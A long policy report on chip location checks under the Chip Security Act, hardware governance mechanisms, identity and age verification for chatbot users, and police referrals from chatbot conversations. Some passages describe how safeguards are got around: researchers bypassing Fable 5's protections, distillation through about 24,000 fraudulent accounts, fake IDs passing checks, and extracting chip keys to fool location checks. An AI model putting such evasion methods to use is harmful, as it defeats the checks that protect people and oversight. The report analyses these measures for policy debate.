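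If the final text keeps the June deadlines and becomes law this month, the main duty will begin by December 2027. Commerce would finish its study of stronger features a year later and could take two more years to require any of them.

### How a delay-based check works

The leading method for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. Because nothing travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. GPS cannot be used because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

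The check needs a trusted server at a known position, called a landmark, and a secret key inside the chip. Nvidia's recent AI chips already contain such a key, which lets them prove their identity. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark then stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance.

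If the whole exchange takes a time *t*, the signal spent at most half of it travelling in each direction. The chip is therefore no farther away than

distance ≤ speed of light × *t* / 2.

Suppose a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a signal could travel only 1,200 km each way in that time, so the chip must be within that distance of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds.

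The real distance is almost certainly shorter. Light moves through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would put the limit at 800 km, and the chip also needs time to compute its signature. A careful inspector would still use the vacuum speed, since a smuggler might have a radio link that is faster than fibre.

A fast answer proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy or the route indirect, so an inspector would repeat the test and keep the fastest answer. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying the signal, but can't make it appear nearer because the signal can't be sped up. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's key and put it in another device close to the landmark. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to do this 10,000 times unless all the chips shared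 a flaw.

Precision depends on having a landmark nearby, since each millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the radius. The 1,200 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City, so it can rule out China but cannot distinguish between those cities. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the same city in less than a millisecond to prove that it was not in China.

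IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update for the chips might cost less than $1 million. These sums are small compared with the value of a single large shipment of chips, which can be several hundred million dollars. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 worked with servers rented from Google.

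The exchange with the landmark reveals which chip answered and roughly where it is, but not who is using the chip, what they are asking it to do or what data it holds. However, the June text would let Commerce keep a register of each exported chip's location and current end user, so the government could look up the user's name there.

A location check also cannot recover a smuggled chip or stop it from working. If someone takes a chip to China and disconnects it from the internet, it stops responding to checks. The seller can then identify the customer who lost it, which is useful against a distributor that wants to buy again but much less useful against a shell company that has already closed. Location checks don't help when a Chinese company rents chips over the internet, because those chips are in a permitted location. Only know-your-customer rules for cloud companies or a ban on such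 rentals would address that.

### Feasibility and security

In March 2026 the SIA opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed chip tracking with Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

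Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But the independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed with him that the technology was readily available, and the H100 demonstration worked. Two people also told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

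In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software if they are outside the United States. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

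So location checks seem feasible for a customer who cooperates. The criticism that they are untested is fairer, because nobody has published a trial in which skilled people tried to fool the system on thousands of chips. The SIA also represents other chipmakers, whose products may lack features that Nvidia's have. A trial would also show how often an honest owner's chips fail to respond. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of a million properly located chips were offline on a given day, Commerce would have 10,000 false alarms to sort through. The June text allows owners a reasonable time to investigate and repair a fault before they would have to report it.

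Nvidia objects that tracking and disabling features in hardware would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted by the technology site 3DTested. The company's comparison with the Clipper chip fits a kill switch well but a location check poorly. Anyone who stole control of a kill switch could shut down computers in hospitals or banks as well as smuggled ones. An attacker who took over a landmark server could not read any conversations, and could only learn the rough whereabouts of some chips or report them as missing. However, new firmware can contain mistakes, and a serious one would affect every chip that ran it. The audit option avoids this risk because it adds no code, but it requires letting outsiders into the data centre.

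### Foreign customers' trust

The commercial objection has better evidence, because a bill that had not passed was already complicating legal sales. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip that the company was allowed to sell in China. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators asserted that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and referred to the American lawmakers' call for tracking.

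China is an unusual customer because its government wants the smuggled chips. When congressional leaders moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), which is a complaint about trade. The reaction of buyers in Malaysia, India or the Gulf would be much better evidence about trust, and Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds will provide some. If those customers accept Fleet Intelligence and don't switch to Huawei, whose chips were well behind Nvidia's in 2025, the objection about trust will be much weaker.

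The bill's sponsors instead expect location checks to make it safe to sell chips to more countries. Under both the 2025 and 2026 texts, Commerce would consider loosening export controls on chips with these checks, but would not have to loosen them.

### Whether chips in a data centre raise a privacy issue

Public opposition to the Chip Security Act has come mainly from Nvidia, trade groups and the Chinese government. EFF, the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and EDRi do not appear to have taken a public position on it as of early December 2026, although several campaign hard on other measures in this field. The bill has a broad group of supporters. *Action Alert* (2026), from the national-security lobby FDD Action, urged members of Congress to back it, as did CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group. Elizabeth Warren, one of the most liberal senators, told the December hearing that any chip leaving the United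 States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to."

The digital-rights groups' silence is understandable, because location checks are the least intrusive of the four disputed measures for an ordinary person. The June text covers company-owned chips that sit in commercial data centres and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Thousands of people may use one chip in a day, and knowing that it is in Malaysia reveals nothing about any of them. The rules would also not apply to chips inside the United States, where these groups could most easily challenge them in court.

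A small newspaper or human-rights group outside the United States might run open models on its own server to keep its sources' documents away from a cloud company. If Commerce listed that server in its register, the US government would have a record of who owned it and where it was. Few such groups own data-centre chips today, but they have some of the strongest reasons to avoid being listed.

Tracking a gaming card is close to tracking its owner, because a gaming computer belongs to one person and stands in that person's home. The May 2025 text defined its products by export classification, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has the same classification as the company's AI chips. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware still said the bill would cover high-end gaming cards. The June text exempts consumer hardware. This exemption is one of the text's most important privacy protections, and the argument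 about data centres holds only if the final text keeps it.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends tracking by comparing it to package delivery. "Amazon can tell you where a package is at any given moment," he told the Financial Times. But Amazon stops tracking a package when it arrives, while location checks continue for as long as the buyer uses the chip. People who think a sale should end the seller's control will object to that even if the information is harmless, regardless of how much smuggling is measured.

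### Pressure for stronger controls

The more serious worry for civil liberties is what may follow location checks. Critics of the Clipper chip and of message scanning argued that a government that builds a system for one purpose will find other uses for it. This bill's history offers evidence for and against that argument. Between 2025 and 2026, lobbying led lawmakers to remove the study of checking what chips compute, add the exemption for consumer hardware and make several compulsory steps optional. Lobbying narrowed the European scanning proposal in a similar way.

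But Foster also told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This was his original plan in 2025. Rehman wants Commerce's register of chips to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify compliance with an international treaty on AI. Both are open about these aims, so it is reasonable to expect supporters of location checks to ask for more.

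A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the smuggler still has a working chip. If smuggling continues after Congress has required tracking despite the political drawbacks, the obvious next demand will be a way to switch the missing chips off.

### Chips that report or limit what they compute

Researchers had designed several stronger systems before Foster announced his bill. Most come from people who want governments to be able to enforce limits on training very powerful AI, including under a treaty between states that do not trust one another. A location check cannot enforce such limits because it cannot distinguish a chip training a dangerous model from one serving weather forecasts.

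In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep evidence of large training runs. A chip would occasionally store a hash of the model's weights, which can't be used to reconstruct the weights. The developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the developer's record accounts for the hashes. They could do this in a facility both sides trust, so the weights and data would not have to leave it.

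Other designs limit a chip without reporting anything. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined two of them in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). With offline licensing, a chip stops after a set amount of computing until its owner obtains a new licence. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small, preset group of other chips. This would let someone run a model on a few machines but not join thousands of them to train a new one.

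| Feature | What outsiders learn | What it prevents | Power over the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location signal | Which chip, and its region | Nothing directly | Little |
| Training record | Evidence of what the chip trained | Secret large training runs, if inspectors have access | Inspectors can demand an explanation |
| Fixed set | Nothing | Assembling a very large cluster | A permanent limit, set at the factory |
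| Offline licence | That the owner has asked for a renewal | Use beyond the licensed amount | Whoever issues licences can refuse one |
| Kill switch | Depends on the design | Any further use | Whoever controls it can disable the chip at any time |

The fixed set would do more than a location check to stop a secret frontier training run, and it would reveal less, so a more effective measure does not always require more surveillance. It would burden owners who want to expand, such as a university that buys 200 chips one year and wants to connect them to 2,000 more the next. It would also do nothing to prevent misuse of a finished model, which takes only a few chips.

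Licences are more troubling because the issuer could cut off a foreign newspaper, or a company in a trade dispute, by declining to renew. An engineer could still truthfully describe the system as private, since the issuer never needs to see a prompt. A chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, so a court that wanted to protect the owner would have to order the issuer to act, and it might do so only after the chips had been idle for months.

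*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would check locally that the chip follows agreed rules, without sending the computation to anyone, and changing the rules could require the consent of several parties. This is attractive to rival governments because each could veto a change that served only the other. It protects individuals less well, because governments that disagree about trade may readily agree to ban running unapproved models, and the people who object would have no vote.

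The dispute over chips overlaps with the one over open weights when controls go beyond location. A location signal doesn't affect the privacy of running a downloaded model, but a chip that records its workload or needs permission to operate would let an outside party monitor or control its use. Safety advocates can fairly reply that this is the purpose. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States. If Foster's licensing bill covers them, American owners will need permission to use hardware they have already bought, and digital-rights groups will have a much stronger reason to enter the dispute.

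## Identity checks for people who use AI models, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, the companies behind the leading models have asked some chatbot users for a passport and a selfie. Checks on where chips are, or on who rents them in large numbers, do not show who is using a chatbot. The companies have three reasons for asking, and each requires different information.

| Reason | What the company needs to know | Whom it would have to check |
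|---|---|---|
| Stopping dangerous misuse | Whether the person has a legitimate purpose, and whether the company has banned them before | People who want the riskiest capabilities |
| Enforcing export controls | The person's nationality or residence status, and their location | Everyone who uses a controlled model |
| Protecting minors | Whether the person is above a certain age | Everyone whose age is in doubt |

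Only the first reason can require a name, because police may later need to find someone who planned an attack. But the usual check is a photograph of a government document, which gives the company a name, birth date, document number and often nationality. A company that collected the document for one reason can use it for the other two unless its own rules or the law forbid it.

### OpenAI's checks on developers and security researchers

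In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify their identity before using its advanced models through its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) notes that the company had just announced it would remove certain accounts from China and North Korea. At first, one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, are stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation. They must photograph an original, physical ID from a country on OpenAI's list and may have to take a selfie. A business may also have to supply its registration documents and explain what it will use the models for. OpenAI does not explain individual refusals, and its staff cannot override them, but anyone who fails keeps the access they already had. The help page gives no deadline for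 OpenAI or its vendor to delete the documents.

OpenAI asks for more from people who do cybersecurity work. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, reduces refusals for vetted defenders. This addresses the problem Hugging Face had when commercial models refused to help investigate a break-in. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, relaxes safeguards on some models, and the higher tier, Daybreak Red, also relaxes them on the most capable ones.

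An individual applicant goes through a government ID check, further know-your-customer checks and a security assessment of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The vendor Persona does the verification. The applicant also needs a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret and must be present at login. The ID check ties the account to a person, and the key makes it much harder for a thief to use the account. OpenAI first set a deadline of September 1, 2026 for the key, but its help page now gives existing members until October 1.

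The check is easier to defend than one on every user because it applies only to a small group of people who have asked for something unusual, but it still shuts people out. OpenAI refuses applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. It also removed some Daybreak Blue members' access because of a fault in its own verification process. OpenAI apologised, but those members had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

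### Anthropic's policy and the vendor Persona

Anthropic added limited identity checks to its chatbot Claude in April 2026. On June 8 it published a new privacy policy, in force since July 8, with a section on what it calls verification data. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the list: an image of the identity document and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, "facial geometry templates", and the result of the check. A facial template is a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. Someone whose template is stolen cannot replace it as they would a password, because they cannot change their face.

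The new policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* excludes business plans and the developer platform. It is less clear which consumers will have to show a document. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, described a "small subset of users" who could use the check to appeal after the company had flagged but not banned their accounts. But users may also see a prompt during "routine platform integrity checks", according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Those checks could cover far more people than an appeal process would, and the company has not published what triggers a flag.

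Persona collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems, but its staff can open the records on Persona's platform, such as when reviewing an appeal. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but it has not published that period. A spokesperson did not give one when asked, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks*. The gaming company Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing. The missing retention period is the easiest part of Anthropic's policy to fix, and without it outsiders cannot judge how much data a breach would expose.

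Users also objected to the choice of vendor, Persona. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that researchers had found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and that the messaging service Discord then dropped its plan to use it for age checks. Banks have to screen customers against such lists, but someone who takes a selfie to prove their age has no reason to expect it. Other critics pointed to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund backs both Persona and Anthropic, though Persona's chief operating officer says Thiel has no role in running the company.

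An older version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives the clearest sign that one check serves several purposes. It explained that someone might lose their account after verifying for reasons that included repeated violations of the usage policy, opening the account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. These reasons match the three purposes in the table almost exactly. A user who sent in a passport to show that they were not a hacker could therefore lose the account because of their age or where they opened it.

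### The export order of June 12

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that week, was a version of Mythos with safeguards against cyberattacks. The company would now need a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

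Anthropic could not have legally served anyone without knowing their location and legal status, though Lutnick did not order it to check identities. Location mattered because sending the model to any other country required a licence. Legal status mattered because American export law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as companies incorporated elsewhere. So a citizen could use Fable 5 in Ohio but not on a trip to Paris, and a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could not use it.

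Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationality or location. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up with an email address, that nobody asks their nationality, and that a virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer in Shanghai appear to be in Chicago. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. It switched both models off for everyone.

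The identity checks Anthropic was already introducing would not have solved the problem. Gizmodo notes that most states' driver's licences do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport shows citizenship, but permanent residents would need a different document. The new policy does not cover business customers, which would have had to check their own staff. Anthropic had published the policy four days before the letter arrived, so the order cannot have caused it, and the company denies any connection.

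A report that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the directive. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. That fear better explains a rule aimed at those countries than one that also barred a Canadian in California.

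The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A Fable user receives answers, not the weights. The government's best reply is that a rival can still get some of the technology through distillation, by putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training its own on the answers. But export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A company with staff in Canada sued. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought the department did not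 already have that power.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. So the government did not need to know each user's nationality once it trusted the employer. The government lifted the rest of the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. None of these is a commitment to identify users. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

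That month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The partners were organisations, not members of the public, but officials had obtained a list of an AI model's users without a warrant or a law requiring OpenAI to provide it.

EFF called the June order arbitrary and compared it to the encryption controls of the 1990s, but accepted that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules. The order has given companies a reason to collect more information about their users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would keep their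 access and have less reason to complain than they did in June, when the shutdown affected everyone and lasted less than three weeks.

### Age checks and the children they are meant to protect

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, says AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) are unsafe for anyone under 18. Its 2025 survey found that 72 percent of teenagers had tried one and about half used one regularly, which is slightly weaker than the group's claim that three in four use them. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have sued Character.AI and OpenAI. The case for age checks is that a company cannot give children a safer product without knowing which users are children, and children can lie about their birthday on a form.

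California has passed laws on this two years in a row. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of bills. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) describes the package as adding age verification and procedures for users who talk about suicide. From 2027, under one of these laws, AB 1043, whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the operating system will pass an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, to the apps. Nobody has to show a document. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill backed by Common Sense Media, because he feared it would keep minors from using chatbots at all.

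In September 2026 California extended age checks to chatbots and to social media feeds that regulators consider addictive. McConvey (2026), in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, sees the new laws as an attempt to make checks on the device the standard method. Such checks would be much less intrusive than a passport scan, since the app learns only the user's age bracket, but they are easy to defeat because a child who sets up the device can enter any age.

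Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, alleging that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", as quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The state asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). That year Florida's Senate also considered SB 482, a bill that would require a parent's consent before a child could open a companion chatbot account.

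OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes software that estimates from an account's signals whether the user is under 18 and, if so, moves them to a more restricted version. An adult whom the software misjudges can verify their age to leave that version. Florida can still truthfully say that nobody verifies most users' ages, because the software only estimates them. Anthropic bars minors altogether. Its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that some states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers, and that Claude's app turns away anyone the store has identified as under 18.

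Most adults can avoid a document check if software predicts their age, but with so many users, even a small error rate affects many people. For example, if the software misjudged 1 percent of 500 million adult users as minors (both numbers are invented), five million adults would have to use a product for teenagers or prove their age.

Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting data about children under 13 without notice and parental consent. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) highlights the accusation that ChatGPT feigns compassion to collect minors' data. EPIC argues more broadly that companies should collect only the data they need. That principle fits Florida's demand but complicates the remedy, because OpenAI must learn something about all its users to find out which ones are under 13 and need a parent's consent.

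Some protections need no age check. A chatbot should not encourage children or adults to commit suicide, so a law can require the same response for every user. The argument for checking ages is strongest for things that adults may reasonably want but children should not have, such as sexual role-play.

### Errors and missing documents

EFF argues that no method of checking age combines complete privacy, full accuracy and coverage of the whole population. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment much less critical of age checks, agrees on the main point. It finds that every available signal of age has problems with accuracy or availability, and that fewer people tend to be able to use the most private designs. It recommends letting users choose among several methods.

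Anyone with a camera can have their age estimated from their face, without showing a document. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six programs that do this, and the best average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years. The table shows the effect an error of that size would have, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low.

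| Real age | Judged old enough if the limit is 18 | Judged old enough if the limit is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 90% |

With the limit at 18, the software would let through four in ten 17-year-olds. Companies therefore often set a higher limit and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof. This stops nearly all minors, but most young adults, including nine in ten 20-year-olds, would have to show the documents that the method seems to avoid. Vendors report smaller errors for teenagers than NIST's overall average, which would improve these figures but not remove the trade-off.

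The errors are also uneven. NIST found that they were higher for women's faces than for men's in almost every test and varied with region of birth and picture quality. EFF says such systems misjudge people by skin tone, gender and disability. NIST's results support part of this, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the program, so a law that permits face estimation should require each vendor to publish its errors by group.

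Document checks exclude people who lack an accepted ID. A University of Maryland survey in 2023 found that nearly 21 million adult American citizens had no current driver's licence, and 2.6 million had no government photo ID of any kind. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse expired documents and digital IDs such as mobile driver's licences. This excludes more people, and it prevents users from choosing digital IDs, which could reveal less about them than other documents.

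### Breaches, and the lack of evidence on misuse

Attackers have stolen documents that people submitted to prove their age or identity. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a customer support contractor. Those users had appealed decisions about their age. In July 2025 hackers took about 13,000 selfies and ID photographs from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they date. Women had sent the pictures to join the app, and Tea had promised to delete them. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, which verifies identities for companies including TikTok and Uber, had been exposed online for more than a year.

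Yoti, a vendor of age checks, states in *Age assurance* (2025) that these methods do not keep users' personal information. That may be true of Yoti's own automated check. The Discord case shows that the assurance can fail during appeals, because people whom an automated system misjudges must often send a document to a person, who needs it on file to handle the complaint. Anthropic also gives appeals as its example of when staff open Persona's records.

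There is far less evidence on what identity checks prevent. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but that together with its other safeguards they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". It has published no figures to support this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many people failed a check, how many gave up, or how many verified users it later banned for an attack. If verified users were banned at as high a rate as everyone else, that would be evidence against the checks' effectiveness, although these numbers would not measure deterrence.

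Other cases suggest that determined people can get past identity checks. In 2024, the news site 404 Media bought a fake ID image for $15 from a website called OnlyFake and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. The US Justice Department said in 2025 that North Korean workers had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 companies, which had strong reasons to verify whom they were hiring.

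A check can still raise an attacker's costs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. At $15 each, fake documents for all those accounts would have cost $360,000. A company that trains large models can easily afford that, though it would also have had to produce a matching live selfie for each account. The same requirement would probably be a serious obstacle for a lone teenager or an ordinary fraudster. Identity checks are therefore likely to work best against less capable attackers and worst against the foreign governments that the June order was about.

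### Proving an age without showing a document

The European Commission published a design for an age-checking app in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to test it. It separates the organisation that knows who somebody is from the website that wants to know their age. A user goes through these steps:

1. The user proves their age once to an issuer, for example with a national electronic ID or through a bank.
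2. The issuer sends the phone a digitally signed statement that the user is over 18, with no name or birthday in it.
3. A website asks for proof of age, and the user approves the request.
4. The phone presents the statement, and the website checks that the signature comes from an approved issuer.

The issuer does not learn which website the user visited, and the website does not learn who the user is. But every signature is unique, so if the issuer kept copies and a website handed over the ones it had received, someone could match the two sets and identify each visitor. Giving the phone a batch of statements and using each only once stops two websites from recognising the same visitor, but it does not stop the issuer and a website from identifying that visitor together.

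A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap because the phone never hands over the signed statement, so no one has a signature to match. The proof includes a random number that the website has just chosen, so a copied proof is useless later. The Commission's design started with single-use statements and treats zero-knowledge proofs as an addition, so calling it a zero-knowledge app overstates what the first version did.

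Stronger privacy makes cheating harder to detect. Cryptography cannot reveal that an adult has lent their phone to a younger brother, and a website that cannot tell one proof from another could not detect an adult selling proofs to a thousand children. Designers can make such sales difficult, without identifying anybody, by locking the statement inside the phone's hardware and limiting how many proofs it produces each day. Users then need a fairly modern phone as well as a document.

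A chatbot company could accept these proofs today to enforce its age limit. They would also be better than a passport scan for customers who pay by card, because the company would learn the customer's name but would not hold a copy of an identity document or an image of their face.

### Proving that somebody is one person

To stop misuse, a company often needs to know whether a person it banned has come back under another name. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Microsoft, described a way to do this without using names. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The user's phone combines the secret in the credential with the name of the service to produce a code, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the code comes from a genuine credential.

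A person always gets the same code at a given service, so someone whom OpenAI bans cannot open a second account. Their code at Anthropic is different, and the two companies cannot link the two codes even if they compare records with the issuer. This would let OpenAI enforce its rule that each person may verify only one account without seeing a passport.

The hard part is giving each person exactly one credential. A government can use its population register, but then people depend on that government for access. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans irises instead and has enrolled millions of people. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop in March 2024 over its handling of personal data, including children's. A poor person can also sell their credential, which gives the buyer a clean identity that nobody can trace.

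Personhood credentials do not help police find an attacker, because no one holds the attacker's name. They should satisfy safety advocates who want checks only to exclude repeat offenders, but they will not satisfy those who also want someone to be able to find attackers. That disagreement is worth settling before anyone designs a system.

They do not enforce export controls either, although a similar proof could. A modern passport has a chip with the holder's nationality, signed by the state that issued it, and a phone can use that signature to prove that the holder is a US citizen without revealing their name. Such a proof would have covered citizens with passports in June 2026, but not permanent residents, and it would not have shown where the phone was. It would also have made excluding everyone else much easier.

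### Checking only for the riskiest capabilities

Another way to limit the intrusion is to exempt ordinary use from identity checks, as OpenAI does with Daybreak. People can then ask for a recipe or discuss an illness without identifying themselves.

How well this protects privacy depends on the classifier that decides which requests are risky. OpenAI may block a request it takes for an attack or pass it to a weaker model. A student learning to secure a website may look like an attacker, and would then have to hand over an identity document to get full service. The more requests are classified as risky, the closer the scheme comes to a check on everyone. OpenAI could publish how many unverified users it blocks or reroutes each month, which would show how narrow the risky category is.

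The two goals also conflict at the top tier. OpenAI needs more than a name to judge whether a security researcher's purpose is legitimate, so it asks about their work. An independent researcher who investigates a government's spyware may have better reasons than most both to use such a model and to avoid leaving a record of it. A professional body or trusted nonprofit could vouch for that person with an anonymous credential, but OpenAI does not list one among the documents it accepts.

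### EFF's objection to the mandate itself

EFF calls zero-knowledge proofs promising but does not accept them as an answer to age-verification laws, arguing that they "can't solve the underlying problem when the law itself is flawed". That objection would still apply if everybody had a free credential that nobody could trace or steal, and a website learned only whether the visitor was over 18.

Several of EFF's complaints would then disappear, because there would be no store of documents to breach, no misjudged faces, and no adults shut out for lacking papers. These objections are about facts, and better engineering would reduce them. EFF also fears that once proofs are easy, websites and governments will demand them for more purposes. Experience with the European app could support or weaken that prediction.

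The two sides would still disagree about whether the state may make people prove something about themselves before they read or ask a question, and whether it may keep a 16-year-old from doing so at all. These are questions of values, which measurement can't settle. EFF would still object on behalf of the 16-year-old even if every adult passed the check in a second without noticing. Supporters of the laws think parents and legislators have the right to set such limits, as they do for alcohol.

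American courts have settled only part of this dispute. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornography websites because minors have no right to that material and the burden on adults was incidental. Minors do have a right to read most of what chatbots write, so the decision may not protect a law that keeps them from chatbots in general from being struck down.

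EFF's argument concerns laws that require everyone to prove something before they can speak or read. It does not apply in the same way when a company that is not legally required to check identities asks the few people who want help with hacking tools to prove theirs. Objections to that check are mostly about how long the company keeps passport copies, who else can see them, and whether the government can obtain the list of people checked.

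## Scanning chatbot conversations and reporting users to police, 2025 to 2026

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it sometimes reports users to the police because of their conversations with its chatbot. The disclosure was one paragraph in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about users in emotional distress.

### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI uses software to find users who seem to be planning to harm others and sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement. In 2025 the company did not refer cases of self-harm, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

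The post angered many users. Al-Sibai, a reporter for the technology site Futurism, described fears of swatting (tricking police into sending an armed team to someone's home) and of armed officers confronting people in a mental health crisis. Excluding self-harm cases from police reports reduces the risk of such confrontations but does not remove it, since a person in crisis may also threaten others. OpenAI narrowed this exclusion in September 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

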